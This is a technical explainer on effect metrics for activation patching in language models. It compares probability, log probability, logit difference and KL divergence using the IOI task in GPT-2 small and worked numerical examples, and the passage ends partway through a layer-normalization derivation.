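# Choosing effect metrics for activation patching: logit difference, probability and KL divergence

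## What a patching experiment measures and how it is scored

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values (the activations) from one run into the other, and looks at how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks through the computations inside them. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. Most of the work concerns transformer language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every token that could come next.

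The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a drug that gives patients a headache. Some patients then take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health, so the drug acts partly through the aspirin and partly by other routes. To measure the aspirin's share, a researcher would have to give a patient the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take, but without the drug. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug under otherwise identical conditions, but they can rerun a network on the same sentence with one neuron changed.

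Patching is more selective than ablating an activation by setting it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt carry several facts, including that the sentence is in English and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation destroys all the information it carried. Copying in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language. A patching result therefore always concerns the difference between two particular prompts.

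### The three runs

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), introduced by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which does the task well. Researchers still use this model and task together, as in the May 2026 audit *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

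An experiment on this prompt takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered sentence, such as "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bag to", where the right continuation is "John". In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the clean run. Everything after that component then computes as usual from the mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

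If patching a head moves the model's prediction back towards "Mary", the head's output contains something that differs between the two sentences and that later layers can use. The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and compares the results. A head's patching effect is the change in a chosen metric between the unpatched and patched runs.

### From activations to probabilities

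Each token position in a transformer has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. An attention head moves information from one position to another. An MLP, a small feedforward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score $z_t$ of token $t$. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

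$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, because dividing $P(a)$ by $P(b)$ cancels the shared denominator and leaves $e^{z_a - z_b}$. On IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 between the indirect object ("Mary") and the subject ("John"), which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" on a typical prompt. This difference doesn't determine the indirect object's absolute probability, which averaged 49% because the model also spreads probability over words that are neither name.

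### Patching in two directions

The patched run described above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that component. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers both, with noising as the default.

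Noising and denoising can give different lists of important parts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which a component C works only if A and B are both intact. Denoising A or B alone does nothing, because the other still holds its corrupted value. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds the whole circuit in one pass. If C needs only one of A and B, noising A does no harm because B is still intact, while denoising either one restores the output. GPT-2 small has something close to this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that do most to write the answer, the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

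The meaning of an effect's sign also depends on the direction of patching. Denoising a component that helps the task raises the score for "Mary", and noising it lowers that score. Patching a negative component, whose output lowers the model's score on the correct answer, has the opposite effects. Much of the debate over metrics concerns whether a given metric can detect negative components at all.

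### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Swapping "John" for "Mary" is an example of symmetric token replacement, which replaces key words with comparable ones of the same token length. The alternative, Gaussian noising, keeps the words and adds random noise to their embeddings. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where models store facts. In prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject tokens at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, then restored clean activations one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Despite its name, Gaussian noising can be combined with denoising, as it was here, because it is a way of making the corrupted run.

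Noise needs no matched second prompt, but it produces embeddings the model never met in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined how noise affects the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the answer to the output. On clean IOI prompts these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After a name swap they behave the same way with the roles of the two names exchanged. After noising, they attend almost equally to the two names, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that normally steer this attention. This recovered the full gap between the two names after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean run) and about half of it after noising (0.49). They call this evidence tentative and recommend replacement wherever a suitable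 replacement exists.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that small changes in the noise level matter, because with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still find the right answer.

With replacement, the experimenter still has to choose which tokens to replace. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters both the identity and the position of the indirect object. The prompt "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bag to" changes who the indirect object is but keeps it in second place. "Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a bag to" has no repeated name, so the task no longer applies. This choice matters as much as the metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject, every combination of metric and corruption method missed two of the three heads that write the answer. When they corrupted the first two names instead, most combinations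 found all three.

### The heads behind the IOI task

Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes, and later studies of metrics use their list as a reference. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

In the last step, Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the final position to the indirect object and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary". They would copy any name they attended to, but the S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that lowers the Name Movers' attention to the subject, "John". In earlier layers, Duplicate Token heads and Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.

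Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are Negative Name Movers. They attend to names as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction, so attending to "Mary", the correct answer, lowers the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging helps the model avoid a large training loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. These heads are well-known negative components, so a good check on a metric is whether it detects them.

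Wang and colleagues found these classes by noising heads along selected paths and measuring the change in the logit difference between the two names. Judging metrics against this list is therefore partly circular, because logit difference was used to produce it.

### From a distribution to a ranking

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each patched run returns 50,257 probabilities. Patching one head might raise "Mary" a little and lower "John" a lot, while patching another raises both names at the expense of "the" and "him". The lists alone don't determine which head matters more. To rank 144 heads, a researcher needs one number per head that can be averaged over many prompts. Any single number discards nearly all of the distribution, so the choice of metric determines what information remains.

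Researchers must still decide which heads matter, and many do so by eye from a heatmap. Zhang and Nanda instead count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. The rule applies in both directions, so it can also detect negative heads.

The rule's standard deviation measures the spread of effects across heads, not sampling error across prompts, so detection is not a test of statistical significance. The threshold also depends on the other heads' effects, so one head with a huge effect can widen the spread enough to push a head with a moderate effect below the threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a quarter of the heads (36 of the 144) can pass, however many the task involves. Because each metric has its own mean and spread, a head can pass under one metric and fail under another on the same patched runs.

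### The metrics, as formulas

Here $r$ is the correct answer ("Mary") and $r'$ is the foil, the specific wrong answer used for comparison ("John"). The labels cl, cor and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The formulas below are for denoising, with signs chosen so that a positive effect means movement towards the clean run.

The simplest metric is the probability of the correct answer:

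$$P_{pt}(r) - P_{cor}(r)$$

Meng and colleagues brought this measure into wide use in 2022 under the name "indirect effect". In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points.

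Taking the logarithm first gives the log probability effect:

$$\ln P_{pt}(r) - \ln P_{cor}(r)$$

Log probability measures relative change, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists negative log probability as the score in earlier work on induction, the task of completing a sequence that has already occurred in the text.

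The logit difference brings in the foil:

$$\big(z_{pt}(r) - z_{pt}(r')\big) - \big(z_{cor}(r) - z_{cor}(r')\big)$$

Wang and colleagues made the logit difference the standard score for circuit work in 2022, but Vig and colleagues had used essentially the same measure two years earlier. They studied gender bias with prompts like "The nurse said that" and scored the model by the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". In their example, GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The logarithm of this ratio is the logit difference, because the softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels. Vig and colleagues also tried the difference between the two probabilities, which other researchers have since used for tasks with many right answers.

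The logit difference is still used, usually divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs so that 1 means full recovery. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) scores patches this way, with the token that opens a citation as the answer and the full stop as the foil. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) applies the same comparison to longer texts, using the difference in log probability between a preferred and a dispreferred response. Its activations come from two versions of one model, before and after preference training, instead of from two prompts. A prompt corrupted with Gaussian noise has no wrong answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda took the foil from the matching replacement prompt.

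KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares entire distributions. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over next tokens it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The patching effect is the amount by which a patch shrinks the distance from the clean run:

$$D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{cor}) - D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt})$$

Conmy and colleagues made this divergence the default score for automated circuit discovery in 2023. Their algorithm starts from the whole network, noises one connection at a time, and permanently removes the connection if the divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a set threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two distributions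 lies from their average and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

The log probability, logit difference and KL effects are closer relatives than they look. In the KL effect, the term $\sum_t P_{cl}(t) \ln P_{cl}(t)$ occurs in both divergences and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_t P_{cl}(t)\,\big(\ln P_{pt}(t) - \ln P_{cor}(t)\big)$$

The KL divergence effect is a weighted sum of the changes in log probability over all tokens, where each token's weight is its probability in the clean run. The log probability effect is the same kind of sum with a weight of 1 on the answer and 0 elsewhere. The logit difference effect has a weight of 1 on the answer, −1 on the foil and 0 elsewhere. These three effects differ only in their weights. The probability effect does not fit this pattern because it is a change in probability, not log probability.

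Accuracy and rank are cruder metrics. Accuracy is 1 if the correct answer has the highest logit and 0 otherwise, and the effect is the change in the share of prompts the model gets right. Rank is the number of tokens with a higher logit than the correct answer, and the effect is how many places the correct answer moves up. Heimersheim and Nanda list both as options.

Even accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object to the subject on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. Apart from differences in the prompts, the most likely reason is that the first figure only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John", while the second requires it to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

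### Two patches and three tokens

An invented example shows how much the metrics can differ. The vocabulary has three entries: the answer, the foil, and one entry that stands for everything else. Patches A and B are both denoising patches, so they start from the corrupted run. Patch A adds 3 to the logits of both the answer and the foil. Patch B adds 1 to the answer's logit and subtracts 1 from the foil's.

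| Run | Logits (answer, foil, everything else) | P(answer) | P(foil) | P(everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 1, 4 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 |
| Corrupted | 0, 1, 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.976 |
| Patch A | 3, 4, 5 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Patch B | 1, 0, 5 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.976 |

For example, the three exponentials in the corrupted run are 1, 2.718 and 148.413, which sum to 152.131. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the entry 0.0066. The metrics score the two patches as follows.

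| Metric | Effect of patch A | Effect of patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Log probability of the answer | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Rank (places gained) | 0 | 1 |

Patch A is more than seven times as important as patch B when measured by probability. It is about two and a half times as important when measured by KL divergence from the clean run, which falls from 1.77 to 0.62 under A but only to 1.31 under B. When measured by logit difference, only B has an effect. Accuracy is the same for both patches because "everything else" keeps the highest logit in both patched runs. Rank scores B higher because B lifts the answer above the foil.

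Patch A makes the model more likely to continue with one of the two names but doesn't help it choose between them. The foil leads the answer by one logit both before and after the patch, and most of the probability that A frees up goes to the foil, which rises from 0.018 to 0.245. Patch B swaps the two names' probabilities, so the answer rises from 0.007 to 0.018 and the foil falls from 0.018 to 0.007, while "everything else" stays at 0.976. The model now gives the answer a higher probability than the foil, but both probabilities are still low.

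The KL figures follow from weighting each change in log probability by the clean-run probability. In the clean run, the answer and "everything else" each have a probability of 0.488 and the foil has only 0.024. The foil's large gain under patch A therefore adds little to the sum, while the answer's gain counts at nearly half its size. Under patch B, the log probability of the answer rises by 1 and that of the foil falls by 1, so the effect is only 0.488 − 0.024 = 0.46.

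In the IOI prompt, a head that acted like patch A would carry the information that a person's name comes next, and a head that acted like patch B would carry the information that the name is "Mary". The clean model needs both to predict "Mary". A researcher looking for every part that contributes to this prediction has reason to count the head that acts like A. If the researcher wants only the parts that work out who received the bag, the head that acts like B is the relevant one, and in this example only the logit difference and the rank would point to B.

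## Probability and log probability: floors, ceilings and thresholds

In the three-token example, patch A added 3 to the answer's logit and patch B added 1, but A's effect on the answer's probability was more than seven times B's. The ratio is larger than three because softmax turns equal steps in a logit into unequal steps in probability.

### How far a logit moves a probability

Let $z$ be the answer's logit and $R$ the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. If a patch changes only $z$, then $R$ stays fixed and

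$$P = \frac{e^z}{e^z + R}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dz} = P(1-P)$$

The slope is steepest at $P = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At a probability of 0.03 or 0.97 it is only 0.029, and it shrinks to zero at both ends, which causes saturation.

The answer's log-odds are $\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = z - \ln R$, so they rise by exactly as much as its logit does. The table shows the effect of raising the logit by 2 from three starting points.

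| Log-odds | Probability | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.0155 | 1.98 |
| −1 to +1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| +4 to +6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.0155 | 0.016 |

The same increase in the logit raises the probability by 46 percentage points in the middle of the probability range and by about 1.5 points at either end. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

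This is why heat maps of probability look sharper than the underlying changes in log-odds. Suppose that patching the residual stream at seven successive layers brings the answer's log-odds to −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The log-odds rise by 2 at each step, but the probabilities are 0.002, 0.018, 0.119, 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998, so the two middle steps account for about three quarters of the rise in probability. Someone reading the heat map would conclude that the model does most of the computation in two layers.

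Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics, layer by layer, for one set of patches in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability. Past layer 18, the probability has saturated, and the log probability flattens at about the same depth. This is a single illustrative prompt, but softmax guarantees a similar jump wherever the log-odds pass through zero.

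The curve also distorts how effects combine. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the answer's log-odds, which start at −3. Patching one layer alone raises the probability by 0.072, and five such effects sum to 0.36, but patching all five together raises it by 0.83. The layers seem to reinforce one another when measured by probability, although their contributions to the logits are additive.

Zhang and Nanda patched several adjacent MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, using Gaussian noising and probability as Meng and colleagues had. The peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suspect that joint patching stops corrupted information from flowing between the patched layers, or that several layers carry out one computation together. The nonlinearity of softmax may explain part of the excess, but not all of it, because they typically found an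 excess of at least 20% across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods, and one of those metrics was logit difference, which doesn't pass through softmax.

### The floor under a denoising effect

Probabilities can't be negative, so the patched run's probability is at least zero. Subtracting the corrupted run's probability gives

$$P_{pt}(r) - P_{cor}(r) \ge -P_{cor}(r)$$

Patching into the corrupted run can lower the answer's probability by at most $P_{cor}(r)$ and raise it by at most $1 - P_{cor}(r)$. These limits hold on every prompt and therefore also on average. If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 3%, a patch can add up to 97 percentage points but remove at most 3. The more the corruption lowers the answer's probability, the smaller the further drop a harmful component can cause.

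In the corrupted run of the three-token example, the answer's probability is 0.0066. Adding 3 to its logit raises the probability by 0.111, and subtracting 3 lowers it by 0.006. The logit difference changes by 3 in both cases, but the rise in probability is almost 18 times the fall. Subtracting 30 instead of 3 would barely lower the probability further.

Zhang and Nanda encountered this floor on the IOI task. When they changed only the second "John", the original indirect object had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run over 500 prompts, so patching a head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a negative head had to score below −0.027 to count as detected. This left only the range from −0.027 to −0.03 for detecting negative heads. Of the two Negative Name Movers, head 10.7 fell within this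 range, but head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed.

Head 11.10 reduced the probability from 0.03 to 0.008, removing nearly three quarters of it. If these averages are treated as though they came from one prompt, that is a fall of about 1.3 in log-odds. An equal rise in log-odds would have increased the probability to about 0.106. That effect of 0.076 would be almost five standard deviations above the mean and would easily pass the threshold, while head 11.10 fails it despite an equally large effect in log-odds.

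Gaussian noising leaves the answer with a probability of 0.13, so patching can lower it more than four times as far before it reaches zero. With this corruption, the probability metric detects both Negative Name Movers.

For a cleaner demonstration, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones. This lowers the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005, so no head can score below −0.0005. Activation patching detected neither Negative Name Mover with probability as the metric, but detected both with logit difference.

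Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability must miss negative components whenever corruption pushes the answer's probability close to zero, but this doesn't quite follow from the floor alone. Under their two-standard-deviation rule, with mean effect $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a negative head can be detected only if $2s - m$ is smaller than $P_{cor}(r)$. In the IOI experiment, $2s - m$ was 0.027 and the corrupted probability was 0.03. If every head had a tiny effect, $s$ would also be tiny and a negative head could still stand out. Heads that help the task prevent this because their large positive effects increase $s$. Since researchers mostly run these experiments on tasks where some heads help a lot, the conclusion will usually hold in practice.

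A low baseline probability also makes weak positive contributions hard to detect. If the answer's probability starts at 0.0005, a head that adds 2 to its logit multiplies its odds by more than seven but raises its probability by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The points above concern denoising. Noising starts from the clean prompt, where GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a probability of 0.48 in Zhang and Nanda's data. Corrupting a negative head should raise that probability, which can increase by up to 0.52. This advantage disappears when the clean model is close to certain. At a clean probability of 0.98, corrupting a negative head can add no more than 0.02. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to others.

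### Log probability

Taking the logarithm removes one factor from the slope:

$$\frac{d \ln P}{dz} = 1 - P$$

The log probability has no floor, and when $P$ is small its slope is close to 1, so it changes almost as much as the logit. In the three-token example, raising and lowering the logit by 3 changes the log probability by +2.88 and −2.99, which is nearly as symmetric as the effects on the logit difference.

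Log probability has a ceiling because it can't exceed zero. A denoising effect is therefore at most $-\ln P_{cor}(r)$, and the metric flattens as the answer approaches certainty. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that once the correct answer is the top guess, its log probability hardly rises, even if its lead over the other tokens keeps growing. The flattening matters most in noising. If a component supplies 2 of a clean run's 6 units of log-odds, corrupting it lowers the log probability by only 0.016. In denoising from a heavily corrupted prompt, where a single head seldom restores much, the metric is close to linear in the log-odds.

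Log probability can also give a lot of weight to changes that make no practical difference. A rise from one in a hundred million to one in a million adds 4.6 to the log probability, while a rise from 2% to 100% adds only 3.9.

A harder problem is that the log probability of the answer depends on every logit in the vocabulary. The effect of a patch is

$$\Delta \ln P(r) = \Delta z(r) - \Delta \ln \sum_s e^{z_s}$$

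and a patch can raise it through either term. In the corrupted run of the three-token example, adding 2.70 to the answer's logit raises its log probability by 2.62. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "everything else" raises it by 2.62 as well. Adding to the answer's logit puts the answer 1.7 logits ahead of the foil, whereas suppressing "everything else" leaves it one logit behind, as it was before. Log probability gives no way to tell the two patches apart, and neither does probability, since the answer ends at 0.090 in both cases.

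Heimersheim and Nanda think that raising an answer and suppressing its rivals probably involve different mechanisms, which a researcher may want to track separately. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead uses a metric that combines the two effects. Its questions have four options, so a component can support the right option by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, and the change in the right option's logit alone would miss this. The study therefore measures that change relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. Log probability would also capture the component's effect, but it would capture the suppression of unrelated words too. This lack of specificity is a defect only if the researcher wants to limit the comparison to particular alternatives.

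Log probability is convenient for answers of several tokens because the log probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this to study how vision-language models read values off bar charts. For each candidate number, it sums the log probability of every token given the tokens before it, then subtracts the total for the altered chart's value from the total for the original chart's value. This avoids judging a long number by its first token alone. For one-token answers, the resulting margin is exactly the logit difference. For longer answers, the softmax denominators no longer cancel after the first token where the two numbers differ, so the margin also depends on other logits.

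### Tasks with many right answers

Some prompts have dozens of correct continuations. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by the probability difference

$$\sum_{y > YY} P(y) - \sum_{y \le YY} P(y)$$

where $YY$ is the start year's last two digits. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts. To find the parts responsible, they replaced the start year's ending with "01" and noised one connection at a time. The circuit they found kept a score of 0.727 when most of the rest of the model received the altered sentence. When they reversed the arrangement, the score dropped to −0.366.

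A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 small averaged 0.06 on this measure, and their circuit scored 0.08.

For the same task, Zhang and Nanda summed logits instead of probabilities, subtracting the total for years below the start year from the total for years above it. Unlike the two-token logit difference, this score can change when the model's output probabilities don't. If the start year ends in 45, there are 54 endings above it and 45 below, counting from 00 to 99, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Using means instead of sums would fix this, but an ending the model would never produce would still count as much as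 a likely one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two summed probabilities avoids both problems.

The probability difference has its own peculiarity. For a single answer and foil, it factors into

$$P(r) - P(r') = \big(P(r) + P(r')\big)\tanh\!\left(\frac{z(r) - z(r')}{2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For sets of answers, the log of the ratio between the summed probabilities takes the place of the logit difference. The score is therefore a flattened logit difference multiplied by the total probability of the tokens being compared. A patch that only raises this total enlarges whichever lead already exists.

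In the three-token example, patch A's effect on the probability difference is −0.143, because the foil was already ahead, and patch B's is only +0.023. This may matter little after "the year 17" if nearly all the probability falls on two-digit endings. It matters more for verbs, since many words other than verbs can follow a phrase like "The book on the table".

Researchers still use the score in 2026, mainly for tasks of this kind. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses it for subject–verb agreement, subtracting the total probability of plural verbs from that of singular ones after prompts like "The book on the table". *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to greater-than and to an agreement task with about 1,100 verb pairs. For both tasks, the paper lists the logit difference as only an approximation, because it has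 to pick one token from each set of answers. On greater-than, for example, the logit difference compares the year just after the start year with "01". When the only answers in the agreement task are "is" and "are", the paper accepts both metrics.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the probability difference is easier to compare across prompts because it is bounded and takes into account the candidates' total probability, which is the first factor in the formula. Including this total is useful if an effect should count for less when the model was unlikely to produce any of the candidates, but it is a drawback if the aim is to isolate the choice between them.

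The choice of metric may not matter much for judging whole circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often a metric favoured the one that reproduced the full model's behaviour less well on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models, the probability difference did this in 17.6% of pairs, the logit difference in 16.4% and KL divergence in 18.0%. However, a complete circuit usually restores much of the behaviour, so this comparison gives little evidence about single heads that score close to a floor.

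### Where probability is the right measure

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes measuring the recovery of the logit difference as standard practice in activation patching. Probability is still a useful metric because a language model normally samples its next word from its probabilities, which the logit difference doesn't determine. On Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer about the same average probability (49%) as GPT-2 small gives the indirect object on IOI prompts, but GPT-2 XL's logit difference is almost twice as large, at 6.85.

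The bounds that cause saturation are useful when averaging because they limit each prompt's influence. In a mean over 500 prompts, a single prompt can contribute at most 0.002 to a probability effect, but one extreme prompt can dominate a mean of log probabilities.

Probability also needs no foil, so it suits questions about one particular word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models use a word that the prompt has told them to avoid. It copies activations from a run without the prohibition into a run with it, one layer at a time, and records the change in the forbidden word's probability. The behaviour in question is whether the word appears, so there is no specific wrong answer to compare it with. The floor still applies, so when the prohibition has already made the word very unlikely, a patch can lower its probability only slightly.

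Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, also use probability without a foil. Their clean prompts are number sequences in which the steps between successive numbers repeat, and their corrupted prompt repeats the number 100. They patch in clean activations and measure the rise in the probability of 100 plus the step that should come next. When they patch the position where the model stores that step, the probability rises from about layer 14 onwards.

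This score suits their question of whether the model can retrieve a step and add it to a new number. It would be poor at finding components that work against the answer, because after a long run of 100s the answer's probability presumably starts near zero and has little room to fall. Softmax may also make the onset at layer 14 look more abrupt than the change in the logits. They could have checked this by plotting the logit difference between the answer and 100.

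Probability is the natural metric for asking how likely an output is or whether a patch is enough to produce it. It's a poor metric for ranking components by denoising, and Zhang and Nanda advise against it in general because it can miss negative components. Researchers who use it can make their heat maps easier to interpret by printing the corrupted run's probability next to them, since that probability limits how far below zero any cell can go.

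## Logit difference: the argument for it and its weak points

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, and when metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. They argue that components add vectors to the residual stream and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream, so the components' effects should add. Changes that raise both answers' logits equally cancel out, and the metric has no upper or lower limit.

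### Why effects should add

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, $c_i$ the part of it that component $i$ contributes (counting the embedding as a component), and $u_t$ the model's stored vector for token $t$. Leaving aside the final rescaling step, the logit difference is

$$z(r) - z(r') = (u_r - u_{r'}) \cdot x = \sum_i (u_r - u_{r'}) \cdot c_i$$

The direction $u_r - u_{r'}$ is the same for every prompt with this answer and this foil. Each component adds one number to the logit difference, which depends on how far the component's output points along that direction. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. If a patch replaces a head's corrupted output with its clean one and nothing downstream changes in response, the logit difference changes by the gap between the head's two numbers, regardless of the other components' outputs. Making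 two such patches together changes the logit difference by the sum of their separate effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a duplicated name. On IOI prompts, it raises the logit difference by 1, but its effect on probability would depend on the baseline, which other patches may have shifted. They argue that a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. They concede that this argument fails for a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

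### Cancelling what both answers share

GPT-2 small does a lot on an IOI prompt besides working out who received the bag. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* lists some likely examples: recognising English text, working out that the next word should be a name, and copying every name in the prompt. These should favour "Mary" and "John" about equally, so they cancel out in the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names, which is important for predicting "Mary" but which they don't want to count as part of the IOI circuit. Patching this head doesn't change the logit difference, but it may change the probability of "Mary".

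They add in a footnote that a head whose output doesn't change between the two runs won't register on any metric. After a name swap, the answer to both prompts is still a name, so a head that raises all names should have much the same output in each run. Cancelling such a head's effect in the logit difference therefore matters most when the corruption changes more than the answer, as noise or an unrelated sentence does.

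The logit difference can include a bias toward one name. Nanda estimates that "John" is two to three times as frequent as "Mary" in ordinary text, and finds that a constant term in GPT-2 small's last step raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", on a prompt where the total logit difference is about 3. This constant is the same in every run, so it cancels out of a patching effect. But it distorts the raw logit difference on a single prompt, so Nanda averages over pairs of prompts with the two names' roles exchanged.

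### A score with a sign

The logit difference is not bounded below like probability or above like log probability, so harmful components can lower it as easily as helpful ones can raise it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", the logit difference detected both Negative Name Movers, whether they used token replacement or Gaussian noise.

A negative score can also come from the corruption itself. Head 0.10 helps with the IOI task by detecting that "John" has occurred before. Under Gaussian noising, it scored as harmful on both probability and KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely destroyed its usual attention pattern, so the patch probably wasn't measuring the head's normal role. Its effect on logit difference was also negative, but too small to count as a detection.

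### Layer normalization

The formula above leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization. Before computing the logits, the model subtracts the mean of the numbers in $x$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned weight and bias. Researchers can fold the subtraction, the weight and the bias into the vectors $u_t$ because these steps are linear. The division is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on every component's output. Some models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction but keeps the division.

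Let $d = u_r - u_{r'}$, and suppose a patch adds a vector $\Delta$ to the final residual stream, which changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The logit difference then changes by

$$\frac{d \cdot \Delta}{\sigma'} + \frac{d \cdot x}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)$$

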